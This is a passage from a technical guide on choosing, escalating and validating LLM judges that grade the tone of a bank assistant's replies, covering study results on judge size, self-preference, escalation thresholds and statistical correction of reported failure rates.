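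Another version blended the two models' scores according to mini's spread. It scored 83.2% on the full set, which included the items used to tune the blend, but 80.2% on about 340 held-out items. The full model alone scored 81.5%, so the apparent gain probably came from overfitting.

Even at temperature 0, a judge can grade the same reply differently from run to run, which affects every comparison between judges. The full model got 72.5% of items right at temperature 0 with one score and 77.1% with the average of eight. Averaging would have changed nothing if the scores had been identical. Lail suspects that tiny rounding differences in the hardware cause the variation. Before the bank draws strong conclusions from 13 replies, it should run each judge twice and count how many grades change between runs.

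The bank can't use Lail's study to choose a tier for judging tone, because the study covered only factual accuracy, staying on topic, mathematics, following precise instructions and safety. Lail also tested only short texts and three models from one maker, and turned reasoning off throughout.

The bank can still use the prices to estimate how much a cheaper judge would save. A single grade from the full model cost about a third of a cent, and mini's list price is 30% of the full model's, so mini would save roughly a quarter of a cent per reply. The bank earlier put the cost of a missed bad reply at £10. If 5% of replies are bad, catching even half a percentage point more of them would be worth about a quarter of a penny per reply, which is more than the saving. On those figures, the bank should prefer the large judge if it is even slightly better at catching bad replies. Cheap judges make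 more sense where a miss costs little, or where an automatic prompt search has to run the judge thousands of times.

### Tuning the model, prompt and settings together

The best prompt for one model may not be the best for another, so choosing a model first and tuning it afterwards can miss good combinations. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched over models and settings together. Their 4,480 possible judges combined 80 prompts, seven open models, four temperatures and the choice of whether to show each pair of answers in both orders.

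They kept the search affordable by dropping weak candidates early:

1. All 4,480 judges graded 400 pairs of chatbot answers that people had also compared.
2. The best 1,200, considering both agreement with people and cost, graded 1,200 pairs.
3. The best 400 of those graded 3,548 pairs.

The search cost about $2,000. Salinas and colleagues estimate that evaluating every judge the way public leaderboards do would have cost about $2 million.

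The choice of judge model made the most difference, and larger models were generally better. The judge's output format mattered almost as much, and asking for a separate score for each of the two answers worked best. Worked examples in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones. Asking for an explanation lowered agreement with human labels, contrary to Google's advice, though all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

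On 3,000 held-out pairs, the best small judge (under 10 billion parameters) agreed with people 45% of the time, the best medium one 47% and the best large one 49%. These figures look low partly because people could also declare a tie, so random guessing would score 33%. Always choosing the longer answer scored 42%. On a second test set, the medium judge scored 78%, the large one 76% and the small one 67%.

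The bank can't copy a search on this scale because, with only 100 validation replies, much of the best score among thousands of judges would be due to luck. But it can borrow the idea of dropping weak candidates early, by running four or five models with two prompts each on part of the tuning set and then revising only the best few.

Salinas and colleagues also measured how well prompts carried over between models. Among the three largest models, the correlation between the 80 prompts' performance on one model and on another was 0.88 to 0.94. Between those three and the two smallest, it was 0.65 to 0.72. So a prompt tuned on a large model will probably suit another large model better than it suits a nano one. If the bank tunes a prompt on the large judge and runs it unchanged on the small one, some of the gap between the two judges may come from the prompt.

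*DramaGrow* (2026), which tests judges of serial drama, found even less carry-over in a pilot. Moving judging setups from one model to others without adapting them changed both the scores and the order of the setups. The pilot had only 25 pairs of stories and wide intervals, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is. A prompt can also carry over well. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, four other judges did better than the one the prompt was written for. The bank can check whether its old prompt carries over by running it on each new model before revising it.

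### Whether larger judges are better at style

Recent studies suggest that a larger model helps less with matters of taste than with matters of fact. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. One used people's preferences between chatbot answers, from Zheng and colleagues' study. Another used answers whose correctness could be checked. These are the kappas for four pairs of models from the same makers:

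| Larger and smaller model | Preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.46 and 0.38 | 0.61 and 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.88 and 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.45 and 0.44 | 0.60 and 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 and 0.43 | 0.49 and 0.47 |

Across the 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on preferences and from 0.27 to 0.88 on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on preferences and twentieth on correctness, so a general ranking of judges is a poor guide to any one criterion. The narrow range on preferences may partly reflect disagreement among the human labelers, which limits how well any judge can score. The preferences also cover overall quality, including that of answers to maths questions, so they aren't a direct test of style.

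Narayanan's study of summaries comes closer, because fluency was one of its criteria. Correlation with the experts on fluency rose from 0.09 for a judge with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.43 for one with 32 billion. The rise was very uneven, with the 7-billion judge reaching 0.39 and the 14-billion judge only 0.27. Narayanan used the same prompt for every size and attributes such dips to sensitivity to the prompt.

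Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using 12 combinations of prompt and scale for each. No model was consistently best. On toxicity, six of the ten models came first in at least one combination, and GLM-5.3 came first in four and ninth in two. The choice of prompt and scale mattered more for toxicity than for sentiment, and people agreed less on toxicity too.

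Larger models can also make the same mistakes as smaller ones. Rao and Callison-Burch used three cheap LLM judges and two classifiers, which output probabilities for the permitted grades without writing text. On learners' essays, dialogue and other material graded on scales, the judges and classifiers agreed with each other more than with people. The LLM judges also repeated most of the classifiers' most confident mistakes, and so did more expensive models from the same makers. In most of these sets, the LLM judges were stricter than people, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. A larger model can't follow a convention that nobody has written down, so the bank would do better to add such conventions to the rubric.

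Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer another explanation of why judges of very different sizes can disagree about quality. They had 21 models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes. Among the 19 models not heavily swayed by the order of the answers, pairs of judges that preferred different answers overall still agreed on 86% of the attributes on which both gave a clear verdict. These judges mostly detected the same differences but weighted them differently. One model, for example, weighted empathy more than correctness. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to reference labels, agreement with the labels on new pairs rose for all 21 models, from 66% to 72% on average.

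This suggests that model size may matter less when the judge has one narrow criterion and the rubric explains how to weigh its parts. But the 86% measures agreement between models, which could all misread tone in the same way, as the three models in the empathy study did with dismissiveness. None of these studies compared model tiers against human labels of tone alone, so the bank has to rely on its own validation set.

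### Reasoning effort

Many models can reason at length before they answer, and users can set the amount of reasoning. More reasoning costs more, so the bank should treat the same model at low and high effort as two candidates.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no difference in accuracy between low and medium reasoning effort, but they tested this only on checking answers against a reference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on people's preferences in creative writing and found no consistent advantage for models that reasoned. The judges, none of them tuned, averaged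 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

Other results favour more effort. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which grades how AI agents use a computer, found that a smaller model at higher effort often beat a larger one at lower effort for less money. But more effort made two models worse at judging whether a step was feasible, one of the more subjective questions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that higher effort improved trained judges, but it measured agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

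Google recommends high effort for judges that reason. But low effort is a sensible start for judging tone, since there are few steps to check. The bank should use higher effort only if it improves the validation results.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may be lenient towards text from its own model or from other models by the same maker. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to have favoured a familiar style, which is a particular worry when judging tone.

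Other studies found smaller effects. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to fail responses from their own model families, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. *MA-Bench* (2026), which grades written plans, found that no judge favoured its own family by more than 0.03 in average score.

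The bank can use the same simple check as *MA-Bench*. Suppose its assistant runs on a model from maker X, and it is considering a judge from X and another from Y. Both judges grade replies from the assistant and from a model by a third maker:

| | Judge X passes | Judge Y passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from X's model | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Replies from another maker's model | 83% | 79% | 4 points |

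Judge X is more lenient in general, which explains four points of the gap. The other four may come from bias, either in judge X towards its own model family or in judge Y against that family. Human labels for both sets of replies would help show which judge is wrong.

Even then, a judge can pass its own family's bad replies because they are hard to assess. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

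A bank that only monitors its current assistant does not need to correct separately for favouritism when it chooses a judge. The validation replies all come from that assistant, so a judge that is too lenient towards them will have low recall on FAIL. Favouritism matters when the bank compares its assistant with one built on another maker's model, because a biased judge could change which assistant scores higher. For that comparison, the bank should use a judge from a third maker and check it against human labels for replies from both assistants.

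## Scaling a judge up or down by measured disagreement

The bank's judge may differ from the staff on many of the validation replies, or it may give one reply a PASS on three runs and a FAIL on two. Frequent differences from the staff are a reason to change the judge for the whole criterion, while a split over one reply is at most a reason to escalate that reply to a stronger judge or a person. A team that confuses the two can end up paying for a large model to regrade thousands of replies when the problem is the rubric.

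### Changing the judge for a whole criterion

The bank needs to use the same validation replies to measure how well people agree with one another, how well the judge agrees with people, and how well a smaller and a larger model would do. It should compare the judge's agreement figure with a matched human baseline, as He and colleagues did.

| What the bank finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A smaller model meets the target, and the interval rules out any shortfall that would matter | Use the smaller model |
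| People agree, the judge misses the target, and a larger model corrects many of its mistakes | Use the larger model |
| People agree, and the larger model repeats the mistakes | Improve the rubric, the examples or the context |
| People disagree, and their reasons show that they read the rubric differently | Rewrite the rubric and relabel before testing any model |
| People still disagree after that, and the judge is about as close to them as they are to each other | Keep the cheapest judge that manages this, and report the disagreement |
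| People agree, and no judge comes near them after several revisions | Leave the criterion to people |

No published study seems to have tested these rules together. Margins of error will often be too wide for a team to tell which of two rows applies.

A larger model can't fix a criterion that people disagree about. Suppose all the staff agree on half of the replies and split 60 to 40 on the other half. A judge that always gives the more popular grade will match a randomly chosen member of staff on 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% of replies. If the small judge already matches on 78%, a perfect model could add at most two percentage points. A clearer rubric could add more, because all the staff might then agree on some of the replies that now split them.

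Larger models help most when judging requires reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and costs 277 times less. The two scored within about two points on judging the quality of chat replies and on checking facts with the evidence supplied, but Jev trailed by 14 points on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. The gap may be small for tone, which requires little reasoning, but Jev was also more easily misled by style. When the worse answer was more elaborately written, Jev's accuracy fell from 85% to 77%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 92% to 90%. Gushing replies are often elaborate, so the bank should test a smaller model on them separately before switching to it.

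When a larger model repeats a smaller one's mistakes, as the more expensive models did in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the rubric is a likely cause. The largest gap was in learners' essays, where 36% of the human grades were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most about 4% for Jev and each of the three cheap LLM judges. Example essays for each level might correct this, though the study didn't test them. The rubric's wording can't be the whole explanation, because another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, used the same text and graded the essays about as accurately as a human rater.

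Sometimes no model is good enough to act as the judge. Li, Miao and colleagues asked three models whether general chatbot answers contained invented facts, without giving them a source to check against. The models matched people on 54% to 56% of answers, where guessing would match half, and the strongest did almost no better than the cheapest. The models also gave their verdicts average probabilities above 90%. A team in that position should supply a source or leave the grading to people.

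### Signs that a single grade may be wrong

Escalation requires a confidence signal that is usually lower for wrong grades than for right ones. The common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the signal is no better than chance at telling right grades from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

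The simplest way to measure disagreement is to run the judge again and see whether the grade changes. This works with any model, but five runs cost five times as much, and a judge can repeat the same mistake on every run, as Tiwari's did. In Lail's comparison of three model tiers, sending answers with varying scores to a larger model did worse than taking more scores from the small one.

Asking the judge how confident it is seems to be riskier. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the results of rolling 500 three-sided dice, given descriptions that ranged from nothing to nearly the full answer. With no description, the model reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100. When a description revealed only that a die was weighted, reported confidence fell to 0.4, though the predictions were about as wrong as before. With the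 fullest descriptions, the predictions were almost perfect, but reported confidence was 15.

Li, Miao and colleagues got better results by asking for a probability for each grade. The probabilities GPT-6 wrote had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on three benchmarks, and Jev's had 0.75 to 0.88. Those benchmarks mostly involved judging which answer was correct or safe. On Rao and Callison-Burch's graded material, which is closer to style, the AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets and 0.49 on the essays. A bank that uses confidence to decide what to escalate therefore has to test that confidence against its own tone labels.

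Even a good signal doesn't show why a grade is uncertain. If a judge predicts that half the staff would fail a reply, the staff may be split, or the judge may be unable to predict their labels well. Another label helps only in the second case. Lail separates the two cases by treating the judge's prediction as a few labels and adding the real ones to them. Suppose the prediction is worth five labels. With no real labels, the estimated share of staff who would fail the reply is 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After ten real labels that split evenly, the estimate is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 12 points, so an eleventh label would add little.

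Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Sending experts a tenth of the pairs, chosen by the judge's ignorance, removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2, and choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, nearly as much as choosing by ignorance. Most of the bank's replies have no labels, so counting labels can't rank them, and the test doesn't show that Lail's model could.

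As a simpler check, the bank can have three staff members label 50 of the replies that its judge grades inconsistently. If the staff also disagree on most of them, escalation would only add one more opinion, and a rule for borderline replies would help more.

### When judges agree with each other

When two judges disagree about a PASS/FAIL grade, one of them doesn't match the label, so disagreement is a reasonable signal for escalation. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the grade is right, because both judges can make the same mistake. The bank's large and small judges were both wrong on 10 of the 100 validation replies. Given their error rates of 14% and 19%, they would both have been wrong on about three if their mistakes were independent.

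The most direct evidence comes from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, in which Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues also measured how well the five judges agreed with each other and how well the three people did. The study calls linguistic acceptability and hallucinations subjective and task quality verifiable. These are average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge with person, as a share of person with person |
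|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with the people. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one. A team that measured only agreement among the judges would have thought them as dependable as a human panel.

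Adding more judges helped only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges and a held-out person with the average of the other two people. They report angles between sets of scores, which convert to these approximate correlations:

| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | Projected limit for any number of judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
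| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

A panel of five judges beat one person on task quality, but not on hallucinations or linguistic acceptability. The projected limit for larger panels assumes that any added judges would resemble these five. On hallucinations, that limit is so slightly below one person's performance that the difference hardly matters. The case against panels is stronger on linguistic acceptability.

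On a second set of answers, about community health, the judges agreed with each other more than with people when choosing between two answers (a kappa of 0.45 versus 0.13). The gap also varies by language. In the first set, the judges' correlation with each other was 0.23 higher than their correlation with people in Bengali, but less than 0.01 higher in Telugu.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend four steps before anyone relies on agreement between judges:

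1. Check whether the judges' scores are related to people's by more than chance, and report all three kinds of agreement together.
2. Hold out each person in turn to find the level that a judge should reach.
3. Trust a panel only if the judges' shared standard also agrees with people's.
4. If it doesn't, add examples that people have graded instead of more judges.

The study didn't test tone, and the nearest criterion it did test was linguistic acceptability. The contrast with verifiable criteria is based only on task quality. The judges also included old models such as GPT-4. Still, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they judged tone correctly.

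Newer models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judges also agreed with each other more than with people, and taking the median of several judges' grades never did significantly better than using the most accurate single judge. But on four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges agreed with the labels at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. Judges that agree with each other can therefore also agree well with people, but checking whether they do requires human labels.

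*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) recommends adding a judge to a panel only if it reduces the error on labelled examples. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the method kept one judge, which was right on 62.6% of pairs, compared with 61.9% for a simple panel of seven. It also kept one judge for scoring summaries. Extra judges helped on a test of following instructions, where the method reached 73% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best single judge. Most of the judges were small models, so the rule is more useful to the bank than the scores are.

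### Setting an escalation threshold

A confidence of 90% can mean different things on different criteria, so the threshold has to come from labelled examples of the material the judge will grade. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, Li, Miao and colleagues could accept all of Jev's verdicts on everyday comparisons but had to escalate 90% of those on hard questions. They recommend this procedure:

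1. Run the cheap judge and the strong one on about 100 labelled items.
2. For each candidate threshold, work out the grades that escalation would produce. Score an item +1 if only these grades are right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Calculate the average score *d* and the standard deviation *s*.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which *d* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* is at least −0.02, where *n* is the number of items. This allows a loss of two percentage points.

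Suppose escalation loses two of the bank's 100 replies compared with the large judge and gains none. The average is −0.02 and *s* is 0.14, so the lower bound is −0.02 − 0.023, or about −0.043. The bank should try a stricter threshold, even though the average alone looks acceptable.

In simulations, thresholds chosen from the average alone lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, even with more labels. Using the lower bound cut this to about 5% with 96 labels. In a live test on 570 new pairs of answers, the procedure matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76% for Jev alone, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Escalation saves little or nothing if the cheap judge is hardly better than guessing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports a case in which such a judge had to escalate 92% to 100% of items.

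The bank should use a different threshold, because missing a bad reply costs it ten times as much as having staff read a reply. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, staff should read every reply with more than a 10% chance of being bad. A reply that the judge passes with 80% confidence has a 20% chance of being bad, so a person should read it even though PASS is probably right.

### The guarantee in Trust or Escalate

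*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes the method with the strongest guarantee. The method chooses the better of two outputs, or declines to choose when no judge is confident enough. For example, a team might want at least 85% of the accepted choices to match the majority of people.

1. The team puts up to five graded examples from one person in the judge's prompt and records the probability of each answer. It repeats this with examples from up to five people. These are the "simulated annotators". Their average probability for the winning answer is the judge's confidence.
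2. The team runs the judge on a few hundred pairs that people have labelled (500 in the main experiments), starting with a very strict threshold such as 0.999.
3. Among the pairs above the threshold, it counts disagreements with people and calculates an upper limit for the long-run disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before this limit exceeds 15%.
4. On new pairs, the cheapest judge goes first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the next judge tries, and if the last judge also falls short, the pair gets no verdict.

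The upper limit is the highest disagreement rate that would produce as few disagreements as were observed, or fewer, at least 10% of the time. If 100 labelled pairs are above the threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 10 of them, not 15. If only 20 pairs are above it, the judge can't disagree with people on any of them.

A threshold chosen this way is guaranteed to deliver the promised agreement in at least 90% of cases. In 1,000 trials on chatbot comparisons, it did so 91% of the time. A GPT-4 threshold chosen from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit, did so in only 54% of trials.

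The price is coverage, the share of pairs that get a verdict. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons when it judged them all. *Trust or Escalate* reports these results for a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Target agreement | Agreement reached | Coverage | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% | 12% |
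| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% | 18% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% | 26% |

All three models are long out of date. The procedure works with any judge, but these coverage figures aren't a reliable basis for planning with a current one.

At the 85% target, simulating five annotators also cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per pair, while simulating one annotator cost 0.66 times as much and reduced coverage only from 63% to 61%. Some of the benefit may come just from varying the prompt. On one dataset, examples with random labels raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71, and real labels raised it only to 0.72.

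The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are random samples from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and judging those of others. The guaranteed agreement held in more than 90% of trials, though coverage at the 85% target was only 55%. The bank would violate the assumption more seriously if it used its current labels, because it deliberately collected a much higher share of bad replies than customers see.

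A random sample creates another problem for a PASS/FAIL judge, because a judge that passes everything would easily meet an 85% guarantee. The bank would need to limit the share of bad replies among the accepted PASSes instead. To promise with the same 90% certainty that this share is at most 2%, it would need at least 114 labelled replies among the accepted PASSes, none of them bad.

People tended to find the pairs left without a verdict hard. On average, 82% of people gave the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the judges decided. Sending the undecided pairs to one person would settle some of them, but on others it would only record that person's preference.

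### What escalation would save on 10,000 replies

Suppose the bank has 10,000 replies to grade. It runs the small judge five times on each and takes the majority grade, which costs $50 and matches the human grade on 81% of replies. All five grades agree on 80% of the replies, and they match the human grade on 86% of those. On the other 20%, where the five grades split, the small judge's majority grade matches the human grade 61% of the time and the large judge's grade matches it 71% of the time.

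Sending the 2,000 split replies to the large judge brings overall agreement with human labels to 0.80 × 86% + 0.20 × 71% = 83%. The large judge costs $100 for all 10,000 replies, so judging these 2,000 costs $20.

| Option | Cost | Replies matched |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, five runs | $50 | 81% |
| Small judge, with split replies escalated | $70 | 83% |
| Large judge on everything | $100 | 86% |

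Escalating replies by measured disagreement works no better here than choosing them at random. The bank could send a random 40% of the replies to the large judge and the rest to the small one, which would also cost $70 (0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $50) and match 83% of the labels (0.4 × 86% + 0.6 × 81%). If one run of the small judge matched 80% for $10, sending a random two-thirds of the replies to the large judge and the rest to that single run would match 84% for the same $70.

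Escalation does so poorly because running the small judge five times is an inefficient way to find doubtful replies, and most of its mistakes are on replies where all five runs agree. It is wrong on 1,120 of the unanimous replies and 780 of the split ones. The large judge would do better on the unanimous replies too, matching the human labels on about 90% of them, but only the split replies are escalated to it.

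Scaling a judge up or down is more economical if a single cheap run provides a usable confidence score. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues) describes a system at Walmart that grades how well products fit customers' searches. The smallest of its three models settles 74.5% of cases in one run and gets 91% of those right. The full system is 89.1% accurate at half the cost of the largest model, which scores 88.9% alone. However, the smallest model alone was 87.5% accurate after training on 1.2 million labelled examples, and few teams have that many labels for tone.

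For the bank, using the large judge on every reply is probably the best choice. It costs $30 more than escalation, and catching three more bad replies, at £10 each, would cover the difference. It's still worth reading a sample of 50 split replies, because they quickly show what the rubric leaves unclear.

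## Correcting reported rates and rechecking the judge

The judge that the bank tested on its held-out replies caught 70% of the bad replies and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. If the bank runs this judge on a month's 10,000 replies and it fails 1,600 of them, the true share of bad replies probably isn't 16%, even if the judge's error rates are the same as in the test.

### Why an accepted judge gets the total wrong

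If 1,000 of the 10,000 replies are bad, the judge flags 700 of them and misses 300. It also wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 good replies, so only 700 of the 1,600 flagged replies are real failures.

In general, the judge's FAIL rate is:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that the judge fails. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives observed rate = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × true rate, so:

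true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the bank, this is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges.

| True FAIL rate | Rate this judge reports |
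|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |

This judge overestimates the share of bad replies when the true share is below 25% and underestimates it when the true share is higher. At exactly 25%, its misses and false alarms cancel out.

The share of FAILs in the labelled replies can differ from the share in the month's replies, because the formula takes only recall and the false-alarm rate from the labelled set. The bank can therefore use its held-out set, where 30% of replies were bad, as long as the judge has the same recall and false-alarm rate on ordinary replies. The formula corrects only the total, so staff still have to read the 1,600 flagged replies to find the 700 bad ones.

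### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The bank measured the false-alarm rate on only 70 good replies, so the 95% interval for that rate runs from 5% to 19%. If the false-alarm rate is really 16%, every flagged reply could be a false alarm and the true FAIL rate could be zero, whereas a false-alarm rate of 5% would put the true FAIL rate at about 17%.

The standard error of the corrected rate combines three sources of uncertainty:

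√(*A* + *B* + *C*) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

- *A* = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of replies judged
- *B* = (1 − true rate)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) / number of good replies labelled
- *C* = true rate² × recall × (1 − recall) / number of bad replies labelled

For the bank, the standard error is √(0.00001 + 0.00104 + 0.00007) / 0.60, or 0.056. The 95% interval is 10% plus or minus 11 points, or roughly 0% to 21%. Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples change this to 0% to 20%.

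More than 90% of the uncertainty comes from *B*, so the bank needs more labelled good replies. Judging more replies would hardly help, because it reduces only *A*. For measuring recall, the earlier advice was to label more bad replies instead, because only those count. For a fixed number of labels, about six good replies for each bad one gives the narrowest interval here.

The bank could estimate the rate more precisely without the judge. If staff labelled 100 randomly chosen replies and found 10 bad ones, the margin of error would be about six points either way, half as wide as the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone, assuming the judge can grade unlimited replies. A judge with 90% recall on both grades does so only if the true FAIL rate is between 17% and 83%. With 95% recall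 on both, the range is 6% to 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction becomes unreliable when recall is close to the false-alarm rate. If a judge catches 30% of bad replies and fails 20% of good ones, the formula divides by 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible rates, such as −3% if the bank's judge failed 8% of replies. In that case, the bank should report zero with an interval and check whether the false-alarm rate has changed.

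### Combining a few labels with many grades

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct the total. Staff label a random sample of the month's replies, and the bank uses the gap between their grades and the judge's to adjust the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on the other replies + (staff's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose staff label 200 replies and fail 11% of them, while the judge fails 17% of the same 200 and 16% of the rest. The estimated failure rate is 16% + (11% − 17%) = 10%. This is lower than the staff's 11% because the judge failed more of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more bad replies than usual.

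With this judge, however, the basic method is less precise than the staff's labels alone. The judge disagrees with staff on about 12% of replies, which makes the gap between them noisier than the staff's own grades. A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge a weight:

estimate = staff's rate + weight × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 uses the labels alone. The best weight for the bank is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 10.6%. Its margin of error is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.2 for the labels alone and 4.7 for the basic method.

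The basic method needs a random sample. If the bank used its held-out set, where staff marked 30% as FAIL and the judge marked 28%, the method would adjust the reported 16% to 18%, further from the true 10%. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method is biased whenever the labelled set has a different share of FAILs from the data being measured, whereas the first formula isn't.

### How many labels a judge can save

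Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels any such method can save. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's PASS/FAIL grades and people's, each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1 / (1 − *r*²) labels used without it. The limit holds for every unbiased method that uses only the grades, however many replies the judge grades.

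They also prove that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the graded model's rate of good answers. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The bank meets this condition. The assistant's replies are good 90% of the time and the judge agrees with staff 88% of the time, so the judge's mistakes (12%) outnumber the bad replies (10%). The judge's *r*² is 0.24, so 200 labels used with the judge give about as much precision as 260 labels alone.

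In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below a factor of two unless a strong model graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The proof doesn't depend on the age of the models, but newer judges may not meet its condition. The proof doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, which may be true of tone. A judge that caught 90% of bad replies and wrongly failed only 2% of good ones would make each of the bank's labels as useful as up to 3.6 labels without a judge.

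Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a formula for planning. If *T* is the number of labels that people would need without a judge, and the judge grades *N* items including the labelled ones, then:

labels needed = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*T* − 1) / (1 − *r*²))

In Kim's example, *r*² is 0.7, and 65 human labels combined with 2,000 judge grades give an estimate as precise as 200 human labels alone. Having the judge grade more items can't reduce the number of human labels needed below 60. The bank's weaker judge would reduce it only from 200 to about 153. To use the formula, you need to estimate *r*² in advance, usually from a pilot.

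Kim also recommends collecting more human labels where the judge predicts them poorly. With 500 items where *r*² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, the best design takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second. In the cases Kim tested, though, this targeting saved at most about 13% compared with sampling both groups at the same rate.

Arawjo suggests aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and not bothering with the judge if it falls below about 0.2. In a month when only 5% of replies were bad, the bank's judge would have an *r*² of 0.15. The bank could still use it to find bad replies for staff to read, but should estimate their total from human labels.

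### Comparing two versions of the assistant

In a comparison, the judge's errors cancel out only if it makes the same mistakes on both versions of the assistant.

Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, with 10% bad replies, but its livelier style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The judge marks 20.5% of the new replies as bad, compared with 16% of the old ones. If the bank corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the old version, it gets 10% for the old version and 17.5% for the new one, so the correction widens a false gap from 4.5 points to 7.5.

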